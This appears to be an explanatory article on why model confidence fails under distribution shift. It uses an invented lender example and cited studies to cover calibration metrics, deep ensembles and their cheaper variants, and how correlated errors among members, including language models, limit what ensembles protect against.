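# Guarding against overconfident model predictions under distribution shift: ensembles, reliability tracking and regime-based limits

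## Why a confident prediction can be wrong after the data change

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. A bank's model, for instance, takes an applicant's income, debts and credit history and returns the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The rule rests on the assumption, usually unstated, that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is now applied to. When it occurs, accuracy tends to fall, but the confidence expressed in the model's probabilities often does not, so people keep relying on them as before. Engineers guard against this by combining several models, tracking how well each has done, and limiting how much they risk on a prediction when conditions change.

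### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. Checking whether that probability is right requires many predictions made at the same confidence, because even predictions made at 90% should be wrong one time in ten. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated when, for every probability p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are right. The table compares two invented models by this standard.

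| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made at 90% confidence | 100 | 100 |
| Predictions that turn out right | 90 | 70 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, an analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

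ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Model B's predictions all fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If it had made another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its ECE would drop to 0.10, even though the gap in the original bin would still be 0.20. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

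The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Each of Model B's 70 correct predictions scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of its 30 mistakes scores 0.9² = 0.81, which averages to 0.25. On a two-way question, always answering 50% also scores 0.25. If Model B had stated 70% instead of 90%, it would have scored 0.21, so its overconfidence added 0.04.

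ECE and the Brier score both have weaknesses. A model that gives every applicant the average default rate has an ECE of zero but is useless for choosing between applicants. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) traces this weakness to ECE not being a proper scoring rule (one that gives the best score to the true probabilities), unlike the Brier score. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adds that small test sets make it unstable. The Brier score responds weakly to errors about rare events, which matters for loans.

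AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well an alarm score ranks cases. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, and random guessing gives 0.5. Doubling all of a calibrated model's predicted probabilities of default would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

### A lender with five models

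In this invented example, a lender uses five models to predict loan default. It makes 1,000 loans a month and learns after six months which of them have defaulted. In normal times, 5% of the applicants to whom the models give a 5% chance of default do default. If all of a month's loans go to such applicants, the lender expects 50 defaults and gets about that many.

Then a recession begins, and applicants with the same incomes, debts and credit histories now default at 10%. All five models still predict 5%, because they use only those inputs and the inputs have not changed. Each month's lending now produces about 100 defaults. By the time the lender sees the outcomes of the first recession month's loans, it has made 6,000 loans assuming a 5% default rate and faces 600 defaults instead of the 300 it planned for.

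The Brier score barely reflects this miscalibration, even though losses double. It rises from 0.0475 to 0.0925, but a model that predicted the correct 10% would still have scored 0.09. The wrong probability therefore adds only 0.0025. The rest of the rise comes from the recession itself, because defaults are harder to predict at a 10% rate than at 5%.

Real lenders wait longer than six months to see which loans default. *Comment*, a reply to the statistician David Hand on credit scoring, notes that defaults arrive over an extended period after the loan, and that the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it. The doubling, though, is more extreme than in at least one real case. In *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), a deep-learning model of American borrowers, realised defaults at the height of the Great Recession were only somewhat higher than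 predicted. The model's ranking of current borrowers stayed stable over the same years, so a check on ranking alone would have shown little wrong.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) distinguish the ways the joint distribution of inputs x and outcome y can change between training and use. They did so because researchers were using terms inconsistently. One published definition of covariate shift, for example, contradicted the usual one.

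Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation P(y|x) stays the same. For example, suppose the lender opens branches in a university town and gets more young applicants with short credit histories, but such applicants still repay as often as they always did. The training data may include few of them, but what the model learned about them still holds.

Under concept shift P(y|x) changes. In the strict form P(x) does not change at all, which describes the invented recession. Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged this the hardest of the types that researchers had tackled. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example of it in lending. (Where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, there is also prior probability shift: the disease becomes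 more or less common and its symptoms stay the same.)

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together, because they considered it rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Evidence from lending suggests that it may not be so rare. In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) used data from the American mortgage company Fannie Mae to train one default model on mortgages from the second quarter of 2006 and another on mortgages from the second quarter of 2010. Between the two dates, the overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks had tightened their standards and turned risky applicants away. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. The 2006 model predicted a rate of 2.4% for the 2010 borrowers in that group, so they defaulted more often than their recorded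 characteristics would have implied in 2006. Better applicants had lowered the rate, but borrowers with the same recorded characteristics had become more likely to default, which offset part of the fall. Anyone watching only the default rates would have missed this second change and concluded that these borrowers had become safer.

The gap of 0.37 percentage points is small compared with the hypothetical doubling, and both authors work for a firm that sells credit software. The case still shows that a falling default rate doesn't prove a model is still sound. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined when new inputs fall where the training set had none, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one.

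### Noise and ignorance

A 5% probability of default can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a word. Before a toss, nobody can do better than even odds on heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili might also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the matter.

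The lender faces both noise and ignorance. Even if it knew that the default rate in a recession was 10%, noise would prevent it from telling which one of ten similar applicants would default. It is also ignorant of the rate itself. A prediction of "5%" alone does not distinguish noise from ignorance, because the figure looks the same whether it rests on ten thousand comparable loans made in comparable conditions or on none.

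The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a new input can separate cases that had seemed randomly mixed, and *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the classification depends on the definition and the class of models considered. If the lender's models have no input for unemployment, swings in defaults that follow unemployment look like noise to an analyst who uses only the models' existing inputs. Adding unemployment as an input makes part of that noise predictable.

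Whether more data would help also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All training data come from region 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden switch, set once by another fair coin, decides every outcome in region 1. One observation from region 1 reveals the switch, but even a million from region 0 carry no information about it. For the lender, region 0 is a run of good years. It could double its records from those years and learn nothing about repayment in a recession, while it might learn a good deal from records of an earlier recession. Real good years do carry some information about recessions, because they include local slumps and factory closures. But Young also shows that if only one observation in 10,000 comes from region 1, a sample of a few thousand still provides very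 little information about the switch.

### Why confidence does not fall on unfamiliar inputs

Training fits a model's probabilities to the outcomes in the training set but doesn't constrain its answers on other kinds of input. The model therefore won't necessarily become less confident as its inputs become less like the training data. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* demonstrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier must label every image as one of ten digits, even a drawing of a shoe, and it may do so with great confidence.

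Training can also inflate confidence on familiar data. The standard loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct answer. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies almost every training case correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In their example, a 110-layer image network's test error fell from 29% to 27% during one phase of training, while its probabilities became worse.

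*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction as an input is scaled up without limit. ReLU networks replace negative intermediate sums with zero, which makes each class's score a piecewise linear function of the input. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a last linear piece that extends to infinity. There, the top class's lead over the others grows in proportion to the distance. The network converts leads into probabilities exponentially, so with two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88% confidence and a lead of 20 gives more than 99.9999%.

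Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but measurements on images support the same conclusion. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs from the set and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its categories. Using low confidence to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

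Changes to design and training can help. Networks built from radial basis functions have scores that fade with distance from the training cases, so they give every class roughly equal probability far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra "none of these" class rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about noise images, which cut its confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but its confidence on photographs from a related collection, CIFAR-100, stayed at 0.76. This training achieves less when the unfamiliar inputs are closer to the familiar ones, and the inputs for the lender's recession applicants are no different from the familiar ones.

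Correcting the probabilities before release doesn't help enough either. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses as a baseline, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. If the lender fitted that constant in normal times, it would leave a 5% prediction at 5%. Ovadia and colleagues tested the correction on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Calibration error was low on undistorted and mildly distorted images but rose significantly as the distortion increased.

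Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight image tasks, including mammography and the recognition of diabetic eye disease, and tested them on realistic changes of scanner, place and population. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks first trained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. These results concern changes in the images, and provide little evidence about cases where the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) concludes that good calibration at the start does not guarantee good calibration later, so it needs continued checking.

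### Three defences for the lender

A model's confidence doesn't show whether its prediction is reliable, so the lender needs another check, such as whether several models agree. Models whose predictions the lender combines form an ensemble, and each model is a member. Training allows members to differ on unfamiliar inputs, so wide disagreement is a reason for doubt. The lender can check for disagreement immediately, but in the recession all five members predict 5%, and their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is reliable.

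A lender can check whether its models have been accurate lately by comparing each ensemble member's past probabilities with what borrowers then did. This check would find 100 defaults where the members had predicted 50, but six months late.

The lender can also decide how much to risk on the models based on the current regime, meaning a period or condition in which the data follow one stable pattern. If unemployment jumps, the lender can shrink its loans or send applications to a human underwriter before any new defaults come in. It gives up some good business with each false alarm, so it has to decide in advance which signs of a new regime justify losing that business.

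## Building the ensemble and combining its members

The lender can treat disagreement as a warning only if the ensemble's members are able to disagree. This is easy to arrange with neural networks, because their training starts from random weights. Two networks with different starting weights can make similar predictions for familiar applicants but different predictions for unfamiliar ones.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a procedure that engineers now call a deep ensemble:

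1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as log loss or the Brier score.
2. Set up several networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the cases differently each time.
4. For a new input, take the plain average of the networks' probabilities for each possible outcome.
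5. Report that average as the ensemble's prediction.

The procedure also works for quantities, such as the amount a lender will lose on a loan. Each network then predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². The ensemble reports the average of the means, μ*, and a variance that depends partly on how far the members differ:

σ*² = average of σ² + average of (μ − μ*)²

The average of σ² is the noise the members predict, and the average of (μ − μ*)² is their disagreement.

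### What averaging does to the probabilities

Suppose three members put the probability that an applicant will repay at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. Their average is 0.85, well below the two higher estimates. If the third member instead predicts default with 60% confidence, its probability of repayment is 0.40 and the average drops to 0.78, even though the members' confidence in their own predictions still averages 0.85. An ensemble that averages probabilities can never be more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident whenever they don't all predict the same outcome.

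Averaging also limits the damage from confident mistakes. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the actual outcome. The table shows log loss for the original three members.

| | Member at 0.99 | Member at 0.95 | Member at 0.60 | Members' average loss | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repays | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
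| Applicant defaults | 4.61 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 2.84 | 1.88 |

The averaged prediction has a lower loss than the members' average in both rows. Its loss can never be higher, because the negative logarithm is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve lies above the curve. The Brier score is also convex, so the same result applies to it. Since the result holds for every case, it also holds under any distribution shift.

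The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, and in each row of the table at least one member did better than the ensemble. It does not cover expected calibration error, which averaging can make worse. When all the members agree, as they do in the lender's recession, averaging changes nothing.

### The 2019 benchmark

The first large test of deep ensembles under distribution shift was the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. They used distorted photographs, rotated digits, newsgroup posts on topics missing from the training set, records of online advertisements, and DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, and several averaging methods that need less computation. One of these methods, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times with a random part switched off each time, then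 averages the results.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of four methods across the shifted versions of three datasets. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The upper quartile shows how the methods did when calibration was poor.

| | Single network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
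| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

The ensemble's advantage on photographs was clearest in the harder cases. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion.

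The advertising data, with 37 million records and 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, look most like a lender's. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in these data by replacing categories at random. The ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's, although its median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385). On the bacterial data, when the test set mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method, the ensemble, was right less than 65% of the time on predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

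In the benchmark, ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five were enough for most of the gain. Each extra member is another full network to train, store and run.

### Seeds, folds and model families

Members trained from different random starts, or seeds, all use the same data. Members also commonly come from cross-validation, in which an analyst splits the data into, say, five folds and trains five models, each without one of the folds. The purpose is to estimate accuracy, but the analyst can also average the five models without further training. Their disagreement is harder to interpret than disagreement between seeds. One model may differ from the rest only because the few examples of a rare case were all in the fold left out of its training.

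In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often confuse deep ensembles with ensembles of models trained on different cross-validation folds. They examined 14 studies of medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions in a scan. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used folds.

They then trained five-member seed and fold ensembles on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Both outlined structures about equally well, but the seed ensembles were better calibrated on familiar data. Their average calibration error was 0.167 against 0.193 for the fold ensembles on MRI, 0.183 against 0.196 on CT, and 0.179 against 0.199 on retinal photographs. Part of that advantage may come from having more training data, since each seed member trained on all the cases and each fold member on only 80% of them. On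 CT and retinal images, the fold ensembles' uncertainty followed disagreement among human experts more closely than the seed ensembles' did.

Under shift, the two kinds of ensemble differed only modestly, and neither was consistently better. The shifted test sets were small, with only four patients for MRI. A lender that already has five cross-validation models would therefore get better calibration in ordinary months by retraining with different random seeds, but it has little reason, on this evidence, to expect much more protection when conditions change.

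Bagging, another way to vary the data, trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. Bagging makes more sense for a method like logistic regression, which reaches the same solution from any starting point, so five seeds would give the lender five copies of the same model.

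The lender could also combine different families of model, which make different assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an applicant's debts are twice as large as any in the training data. A logistic regression extends the trend it has learned and may predict a very high risk. A decision tree predicts the same risk as it would for an otherwise identical applicant whose debts matched the largest in the training data. The two models disagree because the training data has no applicants with debts this large. But different families can still make the same mistakes, so the lender has to measure how often they do.

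For images, ensemble members can start from different pretrained networks. Roschewitz and colleagues built three-member ensembles from randomly chosen classifiers they had trained, which differed in design or pretraining. As with single classifiers, ensembles fine-tuned from foundation models were much better calibrated. The study mainly compared ensembles with their individual members, so it doesn't separate the benefit of mixing pretrained networks from the benefit of using good ones.

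### Cheaper members

BatchEnsemble reduces the cost of an ensemble by having its members share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix W, and each member i has two short lists of multipliers, r for one side of the matrix and s for the other. The member's own weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million.

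Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether such members differ enough to be useful. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026). Under the strongest distortions, its ECE was 0.308, close to a single network's 0.323 and far from a deep ensemble's 0.206. Its members predicted nearly the same probabilities, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical predictions) of 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. On handwritten digits, four BatchEnsemble members almost always gave the same answer.

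Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reported much more favourable results on tabular data and time series in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. Their ten-member BatchEnsembles broadly matched deep ensembles and did better than Monte Carlo dropout. To create a shift in the tabular data, they excluded cases with extreme values of two influential inputs from the training set. On California house prices, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error of both BatchEnsembles and deep ensembles rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while a single network's rose to 0.54.

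Even there, the variance between members rose less under the shift in BatchEnsemble (from 0.001 to 0.073) than in the deep ensemble (from 0.001 to 0.386). An alarm threshold tuned on a deep ensemble could therefore miss the shift when applied to a BatchEnsemble that predicts just as well.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that members differ less in image networks because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture. They acknowledge that this can't explain the result on digits, where Zamyatin and colleagues used an ordinary feed-forward network. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and the favourable ones of BatchEnsemble's inventors mainly to scale, since the inventors trained wider networks for several times as long. The tabular results are closer to the lender's problem, but they come from small networks with two hidden layers of 32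 units. The lender should check that the members actually differ on unusual applicants before relying on their agreement.

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes all the ensemble members from one trained network. It adds random changes to the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares to keep that layer's outputs on a set of training examples as close as possible to the original ones. Each new set of random changes gives another member. The refitting makes the members nearly agree on familiar inputs, but they can differ on inputs where it no longer works.

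This saves a lot of training time. On CIFAR-10, training the original network took 8,010 seconds and building the ensemble added at most about 100, whereas training 50 separate networks would have taken roughly 400,500 seconds. The finished ensembles took about the same time per image to run. Perturb-and-Correct was slightly better than a five-member deep ensemble at separating familiar photographs from those in two related collections (an AUROC of 0.916 against 0.911), but slightly less accurate at classifying the familiar ones (95.6% against 96.6%).

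It doesn't work everywhere. Quint also tested it on predicting how simulated robots move, where the unfamiliar data came from random actions. In one set of runs, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for three robots but only 0.343 for a humanoid, so the ensemble was usually more certain about the humanoid's unfamiliar movements than its familiar ones. It also wouldn't help in the lender's recession, because the inputs are still familiar and refitting keeps the members in agreement.

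### Calibrating before or after averaging

Averaging lowers confidence whether or not the members are overconfident. It therefore improves calibration when they are overconfident, but usually worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery make this argument in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* against the common belief that ensembles are naturally well calibrated. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

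| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Average of these members | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| Members after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Average of the scaled members | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 0.034 |

After temperature scaling, the members averaged about 71% confidence and 71% accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence couldn't exceed that, but its accuracy was 78%, so it was underconfident by several percentage points.

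Some training methods produce underconfident members. One is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks this way on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on noisy ones. The individual networks had an expected calibration error of 0.066, and averaging their predictions raised it to 0.151.

Their remedy is to average the members' probabilities first, then calibrate the average by fitting a single temperature on held-out data. A temperature below 1 makes predictions more confident. At 0.5, for example, an averaged probability of 0.85 becomes 0.97. In the test on noisy photographs, this method reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017.

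When data may shift, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend the opposite order, calibrating each member before averaging. In their tests, this consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data, though averaging first gave a lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks.

The two studies conflict less than their advice suggests. Both found that averaging before calibrating tends to work better on familiar data. Rahaman and Thiery's test on noisy photographs compared their remedy with an uncalibrated ensemble, so it doesn't show whether calibrating the members first would have worked better. The result under shift is likely because averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident, which partly cancels the overconfidence that shift tends to cause.

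Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to their calibration data. With about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images, single networks became better calibrated under shift in all eight tasks. In ensembles, the textures often made calibration under shift worse, including on mammograms and retinal images, and worsened it even more on familiar data. By the same reasoning, the textures may lower the members' confidence enough to offset the shift, so that averaging then lowers it too far.

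Changing the training loss involved a similar trade-off. Roschewitz and colleagues trained some members with two penalties on overconfidence, label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Without later calibration, ensembles of these members were better calibrated under shift in all eight tasks but worse calibrated on familiar data in five of them.

The choice of order therefore depends on how often the user expects a shift and how much harm underconfidence does between shifts. A hospital about to replace its scanners has good reason to calibrate the members first. The lender has more reason to average first, because it spends most months in ordinary conditions, where an underconfident ensemble might predict 8% for applicants who default at a rate of 5%, leading the lender to reject profitable applicants.

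### Choosing the number and kind of members

A sensible starting point is five networks with different seeds, each trained on all the training data and given equal weight. The lender can then add a few members at a time and stop when the improvement in the ensemble's Brier score no longer justifies the extra computation. It should measure that score on loans from a period or region kept out of training, because performance on a random sample of familiar loans is weak evidence of performance under shift. It can use the same test to check whether a weak member is making the average worse.

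The lender should depart from this default only for a specific reason. If retraining is impractical, it can use the cross-validation models it already has. If storing or running five networks is impractical, it can try BatchEnsemble. Perturb-and-Correct suits a lender that has one network that is demanding to train and enough computing power to run many versions of it. Mixing model families is also reasonable for tabular data, although the evidence here doesn't show that it works better than using different seeds.

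Adding more members trained on the same good years won't prepare the lender for a recession. A member trained on loans from an earlier recession might predict a 10% default rate, but replacing one of the five members with it would raise the average only to 6%. The lender would still have a member whose predictions differ from the others, and it could give that member more weight if those predictions later proved accurate.

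## Measuring how often members are wrong together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several programs for the same job and combining the programs' outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

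A lender that combines different families of model takes the same risk. It can measure how much the combination helps by checking how often the members are wrong about the same loans.

### What correlation costs

Suppose N members each estimate the default rate in every region where the lender operates. A member's error is its estimate minus the true rate. Assume for now that each member's errors average zero and have variance s², and that any two members' errors have correlation r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they rise and fall together exactly.

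The error of the average is the sum of the N errors divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N². The variance of the sum has N terms of s², one for each member, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of members. This gives

variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] ÷ N² = s²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

As N grows, the variance approaches rs² and goes no lower. An average of n independent members would have variance s²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the equivalent number of independent members:

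n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

With r = 0.64, 15 members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent members (15 ÷ 9.96). Averaging them leaves a typical error 81% as large as a single member's, compared with 26% for 15 independent members.

| Members | Equivalent number at r = 0.2 | At r = 0.64 | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

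If pairs of members have different correlations but the members are equally accurate, the formula still holds with the average correlation as r.

The formula leaves out any bias that the members share. If every member's errors have mean b instead of zero, the ensemble's average prediction has the same bias, and its mean squared error is b² plus the variance above. The correlation doesn't reveal a shared bias, because its calculation starts by subtracting each member's mean error. Five members could have uncorrelated errors, count as five independent members, and all put the default rate five percentage points too low. The lender needs to check the members' mean errors as well as their correlations.

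### Counting shared mistakes

When members choose between categories, an analyst can count shared mistakes directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use the agreement rate when both models are wrong:

agreement rate = cases where both give the same wrong answer ÷ cases where both are wrong

Overall agreement would be a poor substitute, because two accurate models agree on most cases simply by being right.

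In an invented example, the lender's models classify loans as repaid on time, repaid late, restructured or defaulted. The lender tests them on 1,000 loans with known outcomes from a region it kept out of training. Member A is wrong on 200 of them and member B on 250. Both are wrong on 120, and they give the same wrong answer on 84 of those.

The two members chose the same wrong category on 84 of the 120 loans they both got wrong, an agreement rate of 0.70. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong categories, they would have agreed a third of the time. They were also both wrong on 12% of loans, compared with the 5% (0.20 × 0.25) expected if their mistakes were independent. With only 120 shared mistakes, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way.

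The lender should repeat this for all ten pairs of its five members, then do the same on familiar loans. If the rates are higher in the unfamiliar region, the members fail together more often under shift, and measurements from ordinary months would overstate the protection the ensemble gives there.

Models can have a high agreement rate even if their training wasn't similar. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models may give the same ones more often than by chance. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also raise the rate, because models that give the true answer agree with each other and all count as wrong.

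When there are only two outcomes, such as repaid or defaulted, two members that are wrong about the same loan always agree, so the agreement rate is 1. The lender therefore has to rely on how often members are wrong together.

When members predict probabilities, each member's error on a single loan is its prediction minus the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Because all members share the same outcome, its randomness makes their errors correlated even when their predictions scatter independently around the true risk. If the true risk is 5% and the predictions scatter by about two percentage points, the errors on individual loans have a correlation of about 0.99. The lender can avoid most of this problem by comparing predicted and actual default rates in large groups, such as all loans in one region and quarter.

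Training choices affect how many mistakes members share. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, compared two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 photographs. One combined networks trained from the same starting weights, along with blends of those networks, and the other combined networks trained from different starting weights.

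| Image network (ResNet) | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, same answer | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Agreement rate when both wrong | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy of averaged predictions | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The third row follows from the first two. Even with different starting weights, the networks agreed far more often than the 0.11 expected if they chose at random among the nine wrong categories. The photographs came from the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so the figures don't show how the two kinds of ensemble would compare on shifted data.

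### Votes among language models

Kim and colleagues tested whether models from different companies tend to make different mistakes, using hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

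Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that the models differ.

Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts an agreement rate of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 0.74. Sharing a company adds 0.02. So replacing weak members with strong ones may reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike.

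Shared mistakes also make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, a wrong answer counted as right whenever the reference model had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the reference model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how shared mistakes affect a vote. They gave 15 language models 305 legal questions with four options each.

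| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Best model | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Among the 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent and each model had been right 74.6% of the time, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

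The majority vote was less accurate than the best model, but it was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best. They gave every model an equal vote, including one that was right only 57.7% of the time, which may explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model.

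They interpret the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be correct on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Some of the shared mistakes had a cause outside the models. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly.

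Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, are more hopeful about combining models. They gave five language models 500 everyday calculations, such as loan interest and body mass index, and each got between 45% and 63% right. Correlations between the models' records of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that the failures are only partly shared and that an ensemble could be more robust than any single model, but they didn't test one.

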